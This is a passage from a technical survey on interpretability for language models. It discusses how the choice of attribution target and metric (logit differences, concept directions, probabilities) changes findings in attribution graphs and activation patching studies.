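Many answers are longer than one token, and a common shortcut is to compare only their first tokens. *Beyond Patching* does this for country names, following the original versions of its tasks. If both answers begin with the same token, as "South Korea" and "South Africa" do when "South" is a token, the logit difference is exactly zero and there is nothing to attribute. The problem is harder to notice when an answer outside the comparison shares a first token with one of the two. For example, the logit of "New", used for "New Delhi", also reflects how likely the model is to say "New York".

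The log-odds of two whole answers a and b after a prompt x are

log [P(a|x) / P(b|x)] = Σ_i log p(a_i | x, a_<i) − Σ_j log p(b_j | x, b_<j)

where a_<i stands for the tokens of a before the i-th. The terms for shared opening tokens cancel, so the analyst can append "South" to the prompt and compare "Korea" with "Africa" there. This explains why the model said South Korea rather than South Africa. How it came to say "South" at all needs another foil.

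At the first token that differs, the difference in log-probabilities is still an ordinary logit difference. After that, the model's input differs between the two answers, so no single residual stream contains both. The offsets in the raw logits no longer cancel, so the later terms have to be log-probabilities. Longer answers are also penalized, because every extra token can only lower an answer's total. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this penalty, but the result is no longer the log-odds of the two answers. The later tokens often add little. For example, once a model has written most of a name, the ending is nearly certain.

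*DeltaTrace* (2026) uses a sum of this kind without a foil. It adds up the log-probabilities of a stored response, measures how the sum changes when the prompt's tokens are masked, and divides that change among those tokens. The sum can cover the whole response, including its reasoning, or only a chosen span. If it covers the whole response, a long stretch of reasoning can outweigh a short answer. Scoring only the answer avoids this, but the stored reasoning stays in place, so masking the prompt may barely affect the score if that reasoning already states the answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) treats the output to be explained, whether a single token or a whole sequence, as a choice the analyst must state.

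### Contrasting whole sentences

Comparing sentences is unavoidable for diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many steps, without a fixed left-to-right order. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) studies one with 355 million parameters, using puzzles that list invented facts, such as "every jelpus is a tumpus", and end with a question about which of two categories someone belongs to.

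Their target was the summed log-probability of the correct sentence, such as "Rex is a rompus", minus that of the same sentence with the wrong category, "Rex is a lempus". This is a minimal change at the sentence level, so other differences in wording or length don't affect the contrast. Their attribution method integrates gradients between a run with the prompt masked and a run with it present. The method is linear in the target, so they could compute attributions for each sentence separately and subtract one set from the other. On puzzles that the model got wrong, they reversed the sign so that positive scores indicated support for the sentence it had chosen.

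When the model was right, the facts on the correct chain of reasoning received 15 percentage points more of the positive credit than their share of the text would predict. For randomly chosen facts, this excess was below 7.5 points 95% of the time. When the model was wrong, the excess for facts on the correct chain was still 13.8 points. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model finds the relevant facts even when it fails, and that its errors come from how it uses them.

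That conclusion seems too strong to me. The correct chain often overlaps with the chain the model cited, and in the 42 failures where the two could be told apart, the attribution did not significantly favour either. There were also only 69 failures, after 145 of the 500 outputs were excluded for naming the wrong subject or a category that was not one of the options.

Another experiment shows a risk in using a reference answer at all. A model filled in the missing middle sentence of short stories, and Aswal and Hudelot asked whether it wrote better sentences when it drew more on the surrounding text. Total attribution to the context had a correlation of 0.197 with quality when the target was the original sentence, but only 0.013 when the target was the model's own sentence. They suspect that when the model writes something close to the original, the similarity alone gives the original a stronger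 gradient. The 0.197 correlation would then partly reflect how similar the two sentences were, which the experiment also used as its measure of quality.

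## Attributing to a concept direction

The gap between Austin's and Dallas's logits reflects every difference between the two cities, not only that Austin is a capital. An analyst who wants to know what made the model favour capitals in general can average over many pairs of cities, which turns the target into a concept direction. A concept direction is required for concepts such as truthfulness, which, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out, does not correspond to any particular pair of tokens.

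### How to build a direction

The cheapest method uses only the unembedding vectors. The analyst picks a set A of tokens that express the concept and a set B that do not, and subtracts one mean from the other:

c = mean of u_a over A − mean of u_b over B

With one token in each set, this is u_a − u_b, so a logit difference is the smallest case of a concept direction.

The second method needs two sets of prompts instead of two sets of tokens. The analyst records the residual stream at one layer and position for every prompt, then subtracts the mean of the negative set from the mean of the positive set, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Palit and colleagues did this separately for each layer, using the last token of 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept.

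The third method trains a linear probe on the same activations and uses its weights as the direction. The weights can differ a lot from the mean difference. Suppose the concept raises the first entry of the activations by 1, and the first and second entries contain the same random noise. The mean difference is (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise. A source that writes only to the second entry gets a negative attribution along the probe direction, although that entry carries no information about the concept.

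Palit and colleagues attribute to the mean difference but measure accuracy with a version of it corrected for correlated noise. Their accuracy figures therefore don't apply to the direction used in their graphs.

The last method takes an existing feature's decoder vector or its encoder vector (the row of W_enc that determines what activates the feature). Ameisen and colleagues use the encoder vector as the target when they compute the edges into a feature.

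| Direction | Layer where it can serve as a target | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of mean unembedding vectors | Final residual stream | Any position where the model predicts a token, usually the last |
| Difference of mean activations | The layer of the recordings | The same kind of position as in the recordings |
| Probe weights | The layer of the training data | The same kind of position as in the training data |
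| Feature's encoder vector | The input to the MLP in the feature's layer | Where the feature is active |
| Feature's decoder vector | Any layer the feature has written to | Where the feature is active |

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that moving a direction from one layer to another requires an explicit map between the layers, because vectors from two layers can use different coordinates even when they have the same number of entries.

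*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) provides such a map. For each layer ℓ, the paper computes how a small change in the residual stream alters the final residual stream at the same and later positions, then averages the resulting matrices over a thousand prompts to get J_ℓ. The vector J_ℓᵀu_t measures how strongly the stream at layer ℓ inclines the model to say token t, now or later. Because the map is linear, J_ℓᵀc maps the direction c for a whole set of tokens back to layer ℓ.

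The researchers use these vectors to read activations, but an attribution graph can also take one as its target, as it can any other vector. Such a target would suit the Texas step of the Dallas prompt, where the model represents Texas but is not about to output it. However, each vector stands for only a single token, and the readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

### Why averaging over pairs works

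Many researchers treat a model's hidden state as a sum of vectors, one per concept, an assumption that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes out formally. The same picture can be applied to unembedding vectors. For pair i, such as Austin and Dallas, write

u_a = g_i + c + e_i and u_b = g_i + f_i

where g_i is what the two tokens share (both are cities in Texas), c is the concept of being a capital, and e_i and f_i are specific to each token. The shared part cancels in the difference, which leaves c + (e_i − f_i). Averaging over n pairs gives

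c + (1/n) Σ_i (e_i − f_i)

If the leftover terms are independent, have a mean of zero and have a typical length r, their squared lengths add up. Their sum then has a length of about r√n, and their average a length of about r/√n. The table shows the effect when the token-specific part of a single pair is three times as long as c and roughly perpendicular to it:

| Pairs | Length of the token-specific part relative to c | Cosine between the average and c |
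|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 36 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.96 |

A single logit difference would then be a poor measure of the concept, and halving the error in the average takes four times as many pairs. Adding pairs does not remove any other difference that the pairs share. If the capitals are mostly American and the other cities mostly European, the average will contain "American" however long the lists are. Matching each capital with another city from the same state or country prevents this.

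### A small example

The numbers here are invented. Each vector has three entries: how strongly it represents a capital, something specific to the chosen cities, and how common the name is. Suppose that

Austin − Dallas = (2, 1, −1)

Sacramento − Oakland = (2, −1, −1)

The average is (2, 0, −1). The middle entry has cancelled, but the last has not, because the capital has the rarer name in both pairs. The analyst can remove this unwanted component by projection. If f is the direction for common names,

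c′ = c − [(c · f) / (f · f)] f

With f = (0, 0, 1), the result is (2, 0, 0). Three sources then contribute as follows:

| Source and its vector | Austin − Dallas | Sacramento − Oakland | Average | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Say a capital" (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Live music" (0, 4, 0) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| "Uncommon name" (0.5, 0, −2) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The largest contributor is "live music" for the single pair, "uncommon name" for the average and "say a capital" after the projection. "Uncommon name" keeps a contribution of 1 because it promotes capitals slightly.

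Projection works only as well as the estimate of f. Suppose the analyst estimated f from a list in which the common names also tended to be capitals, and got (0.6, 0, 0.8). The projection would give (1.76, 0, −1.32), and the unwanted component would be larger than before. "Uncommon name" would contribute 3.52, twice as much as "say a capital".

Projecting concept directions out of one another makes them nearly perpendicular whatever the model does, so only the angles before projection could be evidence that the model itself represents the concepts separately. Palit and colleagues describe doing this projection, but they cite the largest cosine that remains afterwards, 0.069, as evidence of that separation.

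### The theory behind token pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give conditions under which pairs of tokens define a direction. They start from counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ in one concept only, such as "king" and "queen" or "roi" and "reine". A concept has a linear representation among the unembedding vectors if every pair satisfies

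u_1 − u_0 = α c, with α > 0

where α may vary from pair to pair but c may not. The log-odds of the two tokens are then

log(p_1 / p_0) = x · (u_1 − u_0) = α (x · c)

so one concept score determines which way every pair leans. This has a useful consequence for attribution. If the condition held exactly, each source's contribution to any pair's logit difference would be α times its contribution to the concept score, and every pair would produce the same ranking of drivers. An analyst can therefore test a direction by comparing the rankings from several pairs. In the small example they disagree, because "live music" comes first for one pair and last for the other.

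Park and colleagues tested the condition on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or semantic relations from a standard set of analogies. For each word pair, they computed the concept direction from the concept's other pairs and measured how well the left-out pair lined up with it. The pairs lined up much better than random word pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the direction from male to female words did not.

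The word "capital" can describe two different concepts. Pairs such as France and Paris, which Park and colleagues used for one concept, define a direction from a country to its capital, while pairs such as Dallas and Austin define a direction from a non-capital city to a capital. Some concepts have no natural opposite, and *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to these, such as whether the output is about an animal.

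### Why the inner product matters

An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is only one of many. Park and colleagues show that training does not single one out. Multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse of its transpose, and all the logits stay the same:

(Au) · (A⁻ᵀx) = u · x

The angle between two unembedding vectors usually changes, however, and so does the angle between two activations.

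This problem doesn't affect a source's contribution to a token-set direction, because that contribution multiplies an unembedding vector by an activation. It doesn't affect the weights of a probe either, if they transform in the same way as the unembedding vector. It does affect projecting one concept direction out of another, because the result depends on an angle between two vectors of the same kind.

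A mean difference of activations isn't a safe target either. Yao and colleagues class it as a displacement, which describes how activations move, whereas a probe is a readout, which turns an activation into a number. The distinction is easy to overlook because software stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose an equivalent model stored one entry of its activations at ten times the size. That entry would be ten times larger in both the mean difference and the activation, so its contribution to the score would grow a hundredfold. A readout's weight for that entry would shrink to a tenth, so its contribution would stay the same.

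How much this matters in practice is less clear. A transformer's normalisation layers use ordinary Euclidean length, so we can't always rewrite a real model in arbitrary coordinates. This is some reason to keep the ordinary dot product.

Park and colleagues instead propose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. The inner product of u and u′ is uᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ u′, where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. They admit that they have no principle for choosing it over others in the same family. This inner product also converts a readout c into Cov(u)⁻¹c, a vector for changing the output. When they added enough of this vector for "female" to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

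The near-perpendicular angles they found are weak evidence for this inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same transformation to a related model and found similar angles between joy and sadness, which ought to point in opposite directions. The pattern also appeared among categories of randomly chosen words, and even with random, untrained unembedding vectors. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. This does not undermine the comparison with left-out pairs, because the random pairs there went through the same transformation.

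Park and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only the final layer. For directions in middle layers, researchers often assume linearity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of earlier work uses the hypothesis mainly to justify its tools. A successful probe isn't enough to establish linearity. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a classifier can separate two classes even if changing the concept moves different examples in different directions. Some concepts also need more than one direction. Yao and colleagues cite the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, so an analyst would need at least two targets to cover them.

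### From concept activation vectors to concept targets

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, before current language models, mainly to explain image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on examples of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations on random images, and took the vector perpendicular to the decision boundary as the concept's direction. They then measured how often a small step along this vector raised the score of a class such as "zebra".

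In that method, the class score is the target and the concept is a possible cause. Palit and colleagues instead make the concept the target. An analyst needs both methods to learn where a concept came from and whether it affected the class score.

Palit and colleagues also had to choose a layer. The layer where a probe is most accurate may only carry information that the model computed much earlier, so they chose the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply, provided that its accuracy was close to the best. In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. A weakness of this rule is that the norm of the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, which can raise an unnormalised score even if the concept is no easier to detect. The choice may matter little in the later layers. From around layers 8 to 12 onwards, graphs from neighbouring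 layers shared about 90% of their features, based on one representative prompt per concept. But small changes between neighbours can add up over many layers.

### Directions that encode a correlate

A direction built from two sets of examples captures every difference between them, which may include much more than the concept. Palit and colleagues built the toxicity direction from toxic sentences paired with polite rewrites on the same topic, and argue that this isolates the intent to harm. But a polite rewrite also removes the offensive words. The two features that carried most of the signal were both in the first layer. One responded to insults about a person's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. The direction may therefore mainly measure abusive vocabulary, in which case a neutral report quoting an insult would score about as high as the insult itself.

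The other concepts had similar problems. The most informative sentiment feature was active on 87 of 100 prompts, about equally for positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects that the text is a review. One of the main features for falsehood responded to place names, which are common in the false statements in the data. Another feature appeared in 71 graphs for reasoning prompts and none for recall prompts, but it detects comparisons such as "formal or casual".

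These findings are evidence against these particular directions, but they also support using concept targets, because the list of drivers revealed a problem that a probe's accuracy would not have. Once the analyst has found a correlate, the best remedy is usually to rebuild the direction from examples in which the correlate varies independently of the concept. For toxicity, these could include polite threats and friendly messages with expletives.

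The opposite mistake is to hold too much constant. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of contrasting "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". A mean difference from such prompts would leave out whatever represents political leadership, because both prompts involve it.

Park and colleagues argue that token-pair directions avoid correlates that a probe would learn from its training texts. For example, if the French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French might partly detect men, but the difference between French and English words would not. This avoids only correlates in the texts. Every pair on a list can still share an unwanted difference, like the rarer names in the small example, and one pair can represent several concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender but are also different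 playing cards.

### Directions that are readable but unused

*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, warns that a probe can find information that has no effect on the model's output. An attribution to that probe's direction can correctly explain the concept score without telling us anything about the model's answer.

Palit and colleagues compared the two kinds of target directly. For each prompt, they built one graph for the concept score and one for the next token, then ablated the features that appeared in only one of them. These are the results at the chosen layers:

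| Model and concept | Score before | Change in score, concept-only features removed | Top token changed | Change in score, token-only features removed | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.52 | −61.24 | 0% | −0.70 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.87 | −12.03 | 25% | −0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.53 | 0% | about 0 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | about 0 | 0% | −0.02 | 100% |

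They conclude that "knowing" and "saying" use separate mechanisms. The toxicity results show that the concept graph found real causes of the concept score. But these results are equally consistent with a direction that the model does not use for its next token, since removing more than half of the score in Gemma changed no top token. The way the features were selected also favours a separation, because each group excludes every feature that matters to both targets. When the researchers removed the shared features in Gemma, the toxicity score fell by 66.02 and the top token changed on 38% of prompts. For truthfulness in Llama, removing the concept-only features had no measurable effect on the score, so the separation does not hold for every model and concept.

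To find out whether the model uses a direction, an analyst has to change the activation along it and see whether the output changes, as Park and colleagues did with "queen". This intervention can also mislead, by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. The choice of output matters too, because a concept may affect a later sentence without changing the next token.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds a concept vector to a model's activations and attributes its effect to features by multiplying how much each feature responds to the vector by how much it affects the output. The features that respond most are only partly the same as those that affect the output most. Some respond strongly but have little effect on the output, perhaps because later layers filter out their contribution. Only features that score well on both measures link the concept to the output.

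### The arbitrary scale of a concept score

The toxicity score was 102.52 in Gemma and 0.43 in Llama. Palit and colleagues gave every direction a length of 1, so the gap must come from the activations and from how each direction is oriented relative to them. The higher score does not mean that Gemma represents the prompts as more toxic, and neither score is comparable with a logit.

A direction made from unembedding vectors is an exception if the analyst keeps its original length and applies the scaling of the final normalisation. Its score is then an average of logit differences, which is no longer true if the analyst rescales the direction to length 1.

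For other directions, a sensible unit is the gap between the two classes of examples:

standardised score = (θ · x − m⁻) / (m⁺ − m⁻)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average scores of positive and negative examples. The average negative example then scores 0 and the average positive example 1. This also supplies a meaningful zero, which a raw score lacks. The fall of 61.24 in Gemma looks like a loss of 60% of the toxicity score. If harmless prompts averaged 80, however, the intervention would have pushed the score far below that of an ordinary harmless prompt.

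The same correction applies to individual sources. A feature that adds 30 to the score of every prompt, toxic or not, will top the list of contributors even though it doesn't help distinguish toxic prompts from non-toxic ones. Subtracting each source's average contribution on the negative examples reduces this feature's contribution to zero, but it requires computing attributions for those examples as well.

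### When the top driver is the concept itself

In the earlier worked example, "say a capital" contributed 2.4 of the concept score of 2.7. The attribution is correct, but we learn little from it beyond the fact that the model moved towards a capital because its feature for saying capitals was active. A good direction makes this kind of result more likely, because a feature that represents the concept should write along that direction.

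The analyst can fix this by making that feature's input the next target, using its encoder vector at its own layer and position. Suppose, as before, that half of the input to "say a capital" comes from "Texas", and the other half from a feature for the word "capital" in the prompt. Dividing the 2.4 in those proportions gives 1.2 to each. "Texas" also contributes 0.1 directly, for a total of 1.3. The explanation now consists of the request for a capital and the model's identification of a state, which is much closer to what the analyst wanted to know. The proportions divide up credit but don't predict what ablation would do, because a feature stays off until its input passes a threshold. Losing half of the input could switch "say a capital" off completely.

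Ameisen and colleagues' acronym graph shows the benefit on a real prompt. A "say DAG" feature helps produce the answer "DAG", but on its own it almost restates the output. The feature's input comes from the letter features described earlier, which can be traced back to the words of the name.

Tracing further back does not recover influences on attention patterns, because the graph holds those patterns fixed. The word "National" had almost no influence in that graph, although the model had to account for the N already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention patterns.

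## How much the choice changes the findings

Measuring how much the target matters requires changing only the target while keeping the model, the prompt and the attribution method fixed. The *circuit-tracer* library makes this possible for features. Its documentation, from Hanna and colleagues, demonstrates custom targets in the notebook attribution_targets_demo.ipynb, and its code for targets contains the classes LogitTarget, CustomTarget and AttributionTargets. The listed command-line options set the number of output tokens and the pruning thresholds but not a custom target, so an analyst has to specify one in Python.

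Measuring how often the leading features change with the target would take many prompts, and none of the studies described so far did this for all three kinds of target. Palit and colleagues came closest. They built one graph for a concept score and one for the next token, and found features that mattered to only one of the two. The other direct comparisons of targets looked at attribution to the words of the prompt instead of to features. Chen and colleagues turned a mostly reversed ranking into a mostly correct one by centring the logit. Adding a foil, as Yin and Neubig did, usually moved the deciding word up the ranking but sometimes moved it down. When Tan and colleagues kept the wrong token and changed only the correct one, about three quarters of the top ten tokens stayed the same. The effect of changing the target can therefore range from a modest change to a near reversal of the ranking.

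### What patching experiments can show about attribution

More controlled evidence exists for metrics, the numbers that researchers use to score an intervention. A metric and a target can be the same quantity, such as Austin's logit minus Dallas's, but researchers use them differently. An attribution divides the number computed on one prompt, while activation patching measures a change in that number on an altered prompt. For a source s that affects the output directly, and a metric that is linear in the final residual stream, the two results are

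contribution of s = d · w_s(original)

patching effect of s = d · [w_s(original) − w_s(altered)]

if the normalisation stays fixed. A source that writes the same vector on both prompts has no patching effect under any metric, although it may be the largest contributor to a single logit. In the five-feature example, "a city name comes next" leads the list for Austin's centred logit, but it would presumably disappear from a patching experiment that replaced Dallas with Oakland, whatever the metric.

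The altered prompt removes much of the shared computation before the metric is applied, so two metrics may agree in a patching experiment even though their targets would give quite different attributions on the original prompt alone.

Some disagreements between patching metrics don't carry over to attribution. Patching can change the output a lot, so the curvature of the softmax affects the result. But on a single prompt, attributing to a probability ranks the sources in the same order as attributing to its logarithm.

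Attribution patching, as Nanda describes it, combines patching with attribution. It leaves out sources that stay the same across the two prompts, as patching does, and the curvature of the softmax, as attribution does.

### Where GPT-2 XL recalled facts

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was the first systematic study of these choices. One experiment tested the hypothesis, influential at the time, that language models use MLPs at the last token of the subject to recall facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. It used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of".

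They altered each prompt in two ways, by swapping in the other subject or by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. They then restored the original MLP outputs at one token position, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They measured this recovery using the answer's probability and using its logit minus the logit of the paired prompt's answer.

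To compare positions, they added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the effects at the middle tokens of the subject:

| Alteration | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means that the last token mattered more. With another subject, the ratio is above 1 for both metrics, but far larger for probability. With noise, the two metrics give different answers about which position matters more. A researcher would have found good support for the hypothesis using only probability, but little using only the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

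The softmax probably explains much of the gap. On the unaltered prompts, the right answer's logit was on average 6.85 above that of the paired answer. Swapping the subjects should roughly reverse this difference. If only those two answers had any probability, restoring an activation that raised the difference from −6.85 by 3 would add 0.02 to the right answer's probability, and restoring one that raised it by 6 would add 0.30. The second effect is twice as large in logits but 15 times as large in probability. Measuring in probability therefore makes positions with strong effects stand out more from those with weak effects, even if both contribute to the same mechanism.

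Dividing by a small probability exaggerates the differences between layers further. For arithmetic problems in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda also tried a metric from earlier work that includes the relative change in the right answer's probability. When they replaced the numbers in the problem, this metric peaked extremely sharply at some layers, because the right answer's probability was usually tiny before the patch.

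The two metrics agreed better about layers. Under both, altering the prompt with noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 at the last subject token, while swapping in another subject produced a barely visible one. Across the settings tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. The choice of altered prompt therefore mattered more here than the choice of metric.

### How probability can hide opposing components

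The same paper compared metrics on the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 small has two late heads that lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which made "John" the correct answer, then restored one head's output at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

The logit difference detected both opposing heads, but the probability detected only one. On the altered sentences, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, and the threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027, nearly all of that probability. The missed head lowered it by 0.022.

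A harsher test replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. This lowered the original answer's probability to 0.0005, too low for a further decrease to be visible. Measuring probability then revealed neither opposing head, but measuring the logit difference still revealed both.

This finding is a good reason not to score patches by probability alone, but it doesn't apply to attribution in the same way. A small probability shrinks every source's contribution by the same factor, so an opposing source keeps its negative sign and its place in the ranking. Attribution patching also isn't limited by the fact that probabilities can't fall below zero, because it extrapolates linearly from the gradient and can predict a negative value.

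### More agreement than the headline suggests

The complete lists of detected heads give a milder picture than the missing one. Each row in this table uses one task and one way of replacing tokens:

| Task and replaced tokens | Logit difference | Probability | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, second mention of the subject | 5 helpful, 2 opposing | 5 helpful, 1 opposing | 5 helpful, 2 opposing |
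| Indirect object, both original names | 3 helpful, 2 opposing | 1 helpful | 3 helpful |
| Naming a later year | 5 helpful | 3 helpful | 4 helpful, 1 opposing |
| Completing Python documentation | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The last row counts pairs of a head and a token position in a small four-layer model, and the other rows count heads in GPT-2 small. In the later-year task, the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17".

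In every row, all the heads detected with probability also appear in the list for the logit difference. The metrics rarely contradict one another here and mostly differ in how many heads exceed the threshold, so someone who looks only at the strongest one or two heads would often reach the same conclusion with any of them. But it is safer to assume that a head found important under one metric will matter under another than to assume that no other heads will.

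One reversal does occur in the later-year task when noise replaces the token swap. Head 1 in layer 6 is among the opposing heads when the metric is the logit difference, but among the helpful heads when it is probability. Zhang and Nanda describe the results with noise on this task as extremely noisy, so the reversal may not mean much. Their logit difference also adds the logits of all later years and subtracts those of all earlier ones. For 1745, it adds 54 logits and subtracts 45, so raising every logit by 1 would raise the metric by 9. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from a shift shared by all the logits, which would cancel if the metric were a difference between two averages.

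On this task, changing which tokens were replaced affected the list of detected heads more than any change of metric did. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the subject, the logit difference detected only one of the three main name mover heads. When they replaced the two original names, it detected all three but none of the heads that steer attention away from the subject.

Zhang and Nanda still recommend the logit difference. Besides the opposing heads, their main reason is that it cancels shared effects, such as that of a head that raises the logits of all names. They add that such a head won't appear under any metric if the altered prompt doesn't affect it. Attribution on a single prompt has no altered prompt to exclude such heads, so their argument is stronger there.

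### Multiple-choice answers in larger models

Patching compares two runs, but researchers can also apply different metrics to the same run. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) did this for multiple-choice questions, where a model has to produce the letter of the right option. They multiplied the residual stream after each layer by the unembedding vectors, as if the model had stopped there, and plotted both the logits and the probabilities of the four letters. They did the same for the separate outputs of attention and MLPs. This resembles direct attribution to a token's logit.

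The paper's main model was Olmo 0724 7B Instruct. The last of its 32 layers raised the logits of all tokens, so it looks important in raw logits, but it had no effect on the probabilities. This layer is a real example of the uniform feature in the five-feature example, and centring the logits would remove the increase.

A second difference would remain after centring. Late MLPs raised the logits of all four answer letters by similar amounts, while attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the chosen letter and the others. If the target were the chosen letter's centred logit, both the MLPs and attention would rank high, because four letters are a tiny part of the vocabulary and raising their logits hardly changes the mean. The MLPs would contribute almost nothing if the target were the difference between two letters' logits.

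The MLPs probably help the model answer with a letter but do little to select which one. Depending on the target, the results could therefore suggest that MLPs help the model answer multiple-choice questions or that they don't.

For the same model and prompts, the choice of target affected the ranking of attention heads much less than the comparison of MLPs with attention. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the sum of the letters' logits with the difference between them. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer noticeably affected any letter, and the heads that affected the sum most were generally those that affected the difference most. A few heads favoured particular letters.

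Probabilities also showed that, when the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first assigned noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. It switched to the offered labels only at layer 29. The difference between the logits of Q and Z can't show this. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore used logits to see what each part of the model adds, and probabilities to see whether the letters are the most probable tokens in the whole vocabulary.

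The metric also affected when a model appeared to learn the task. On a simple colour-copying test, the accuracy of Olmo's base model rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. But accuracy only requires the right letter to score above the other three. The logit differences were still small at that point and grew substantially only with much longer training.

### A direction and the output can agree

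In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a direction with the model's output distribution, which is closer to the choice between a concept target and a token target. To find which parts of a model make it follow instructions such as "use no commas" or "answer in capitals", they copied activations or weights from instruction-trained models into their base versions, which have the same architecture.

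Their direction was the difference between the trained model's mean activations on prompts with and without the instruction. For parts of the model after the layer where this direction worked best, they scored each intervention in two ways. One score was the similarity between the final residual stream and a direction built in the same way at the last layer. The other was how close the base model's next-token distribution came to the trained model's, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. They describe the resulting patterns as qualitatively similar. This supports the view that the two scores agree, though a measured overlap between the highest-ranked components would be stronger evidence.

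Palit and colleagues found much more separation between concept and output. One likely reason is that the two groups chose their directions differently. Sun and colleagues picked the layer at which adding the direction to the base model best restored the instructed behaviour, and they used only six tasks because the directions for the others were too weak. This selected for directions that affect the output. Palit and colleagues chose theirs by how well and how steeply the concept score separated examples, which doesn't require the model to use the direction.

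The layer also matters. For the tasks on quotation marks and on dividing text into sections, the late-layer directions point towards tokens such as "quote" and "section". Moving along such a direction at the last layer directly changes those tokens' scores, so we should expect the two measures to agree. The same agreement would be more surprising in an early or middle layer.

As in Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the intervention mattered more than the metric. Sun and colleagues kept the direction as the metric but switched from copying activations to copying weights. The most important parts then shifted from attention heads in the middle layers to MLP neurons in early layers, and the two rankings had little overlap.

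They also compared copying weights with a gradient-based shortcut for it, using the same metric. The two methods shared about two thirds of their 20 highest-ranked heads. For the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the overlap was 80% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 53% in one with 8 billion and 49% in one with 13 billion. Replacing an intervention with a gradient can therefore change many of the highest-ranked components even when the metric stays the same. This is another reason to treat patching results as only indirect evidence about attribution.

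### Why classifiers should show agreement

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) reports high agreement between contrastive and ordinary explanations in text classification. This seems to conflict with Yin and Neubig's results on grammar, but there is a simple mathematical reason to expect it. A classifier chooses from a short, fixed list of classes. If there are K classes, the centred logit of class t is

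z_t − z̄ = (1/K) Σ_f (z_t − z_f)

where the sum runs over all the classes. A centred logit is thus an average of logit differences. With two classes, it is exactly half the difference between them, and any linear attribution gives the same ranking for both targets. In a language model with 50,000 tokens, the difference from one particular foil is only one of 50,000 terms, and it can behave quite differently from the average.

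How differently depends on how similar the two tokens are. Suppose that their centred unembedding vectors have equal length and that the cosine between them is ρ. The cosine between the target vector for the answer alone and the target vector for the difference is then

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

| Answer and foil | ρ | Cosine between the two target vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The only two classes | −1 | 1 |
| Two of four equally distinct classes | −0.33 | 0.82 |
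| Two unrelated tokens in a large vocabulary | 0 | 0.71 |
| Two very similar tokens | 0.8 | 0.32 |

If the vectors written by the sources pointed in random directions, the last column would also equal the correlation between the sources' contributions under the two targets. The correlation is fairly high for unrelated tokens and low for similar ones. A similar foil such as Dallas therefore makes the question precise but moves the target further from the single logit.

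Real sources don't point in random directions, because many features promote whole groups of tokens, such as cities or sports. The agreement will be worse when these features perform more of the computation.

### When to expect the same answer

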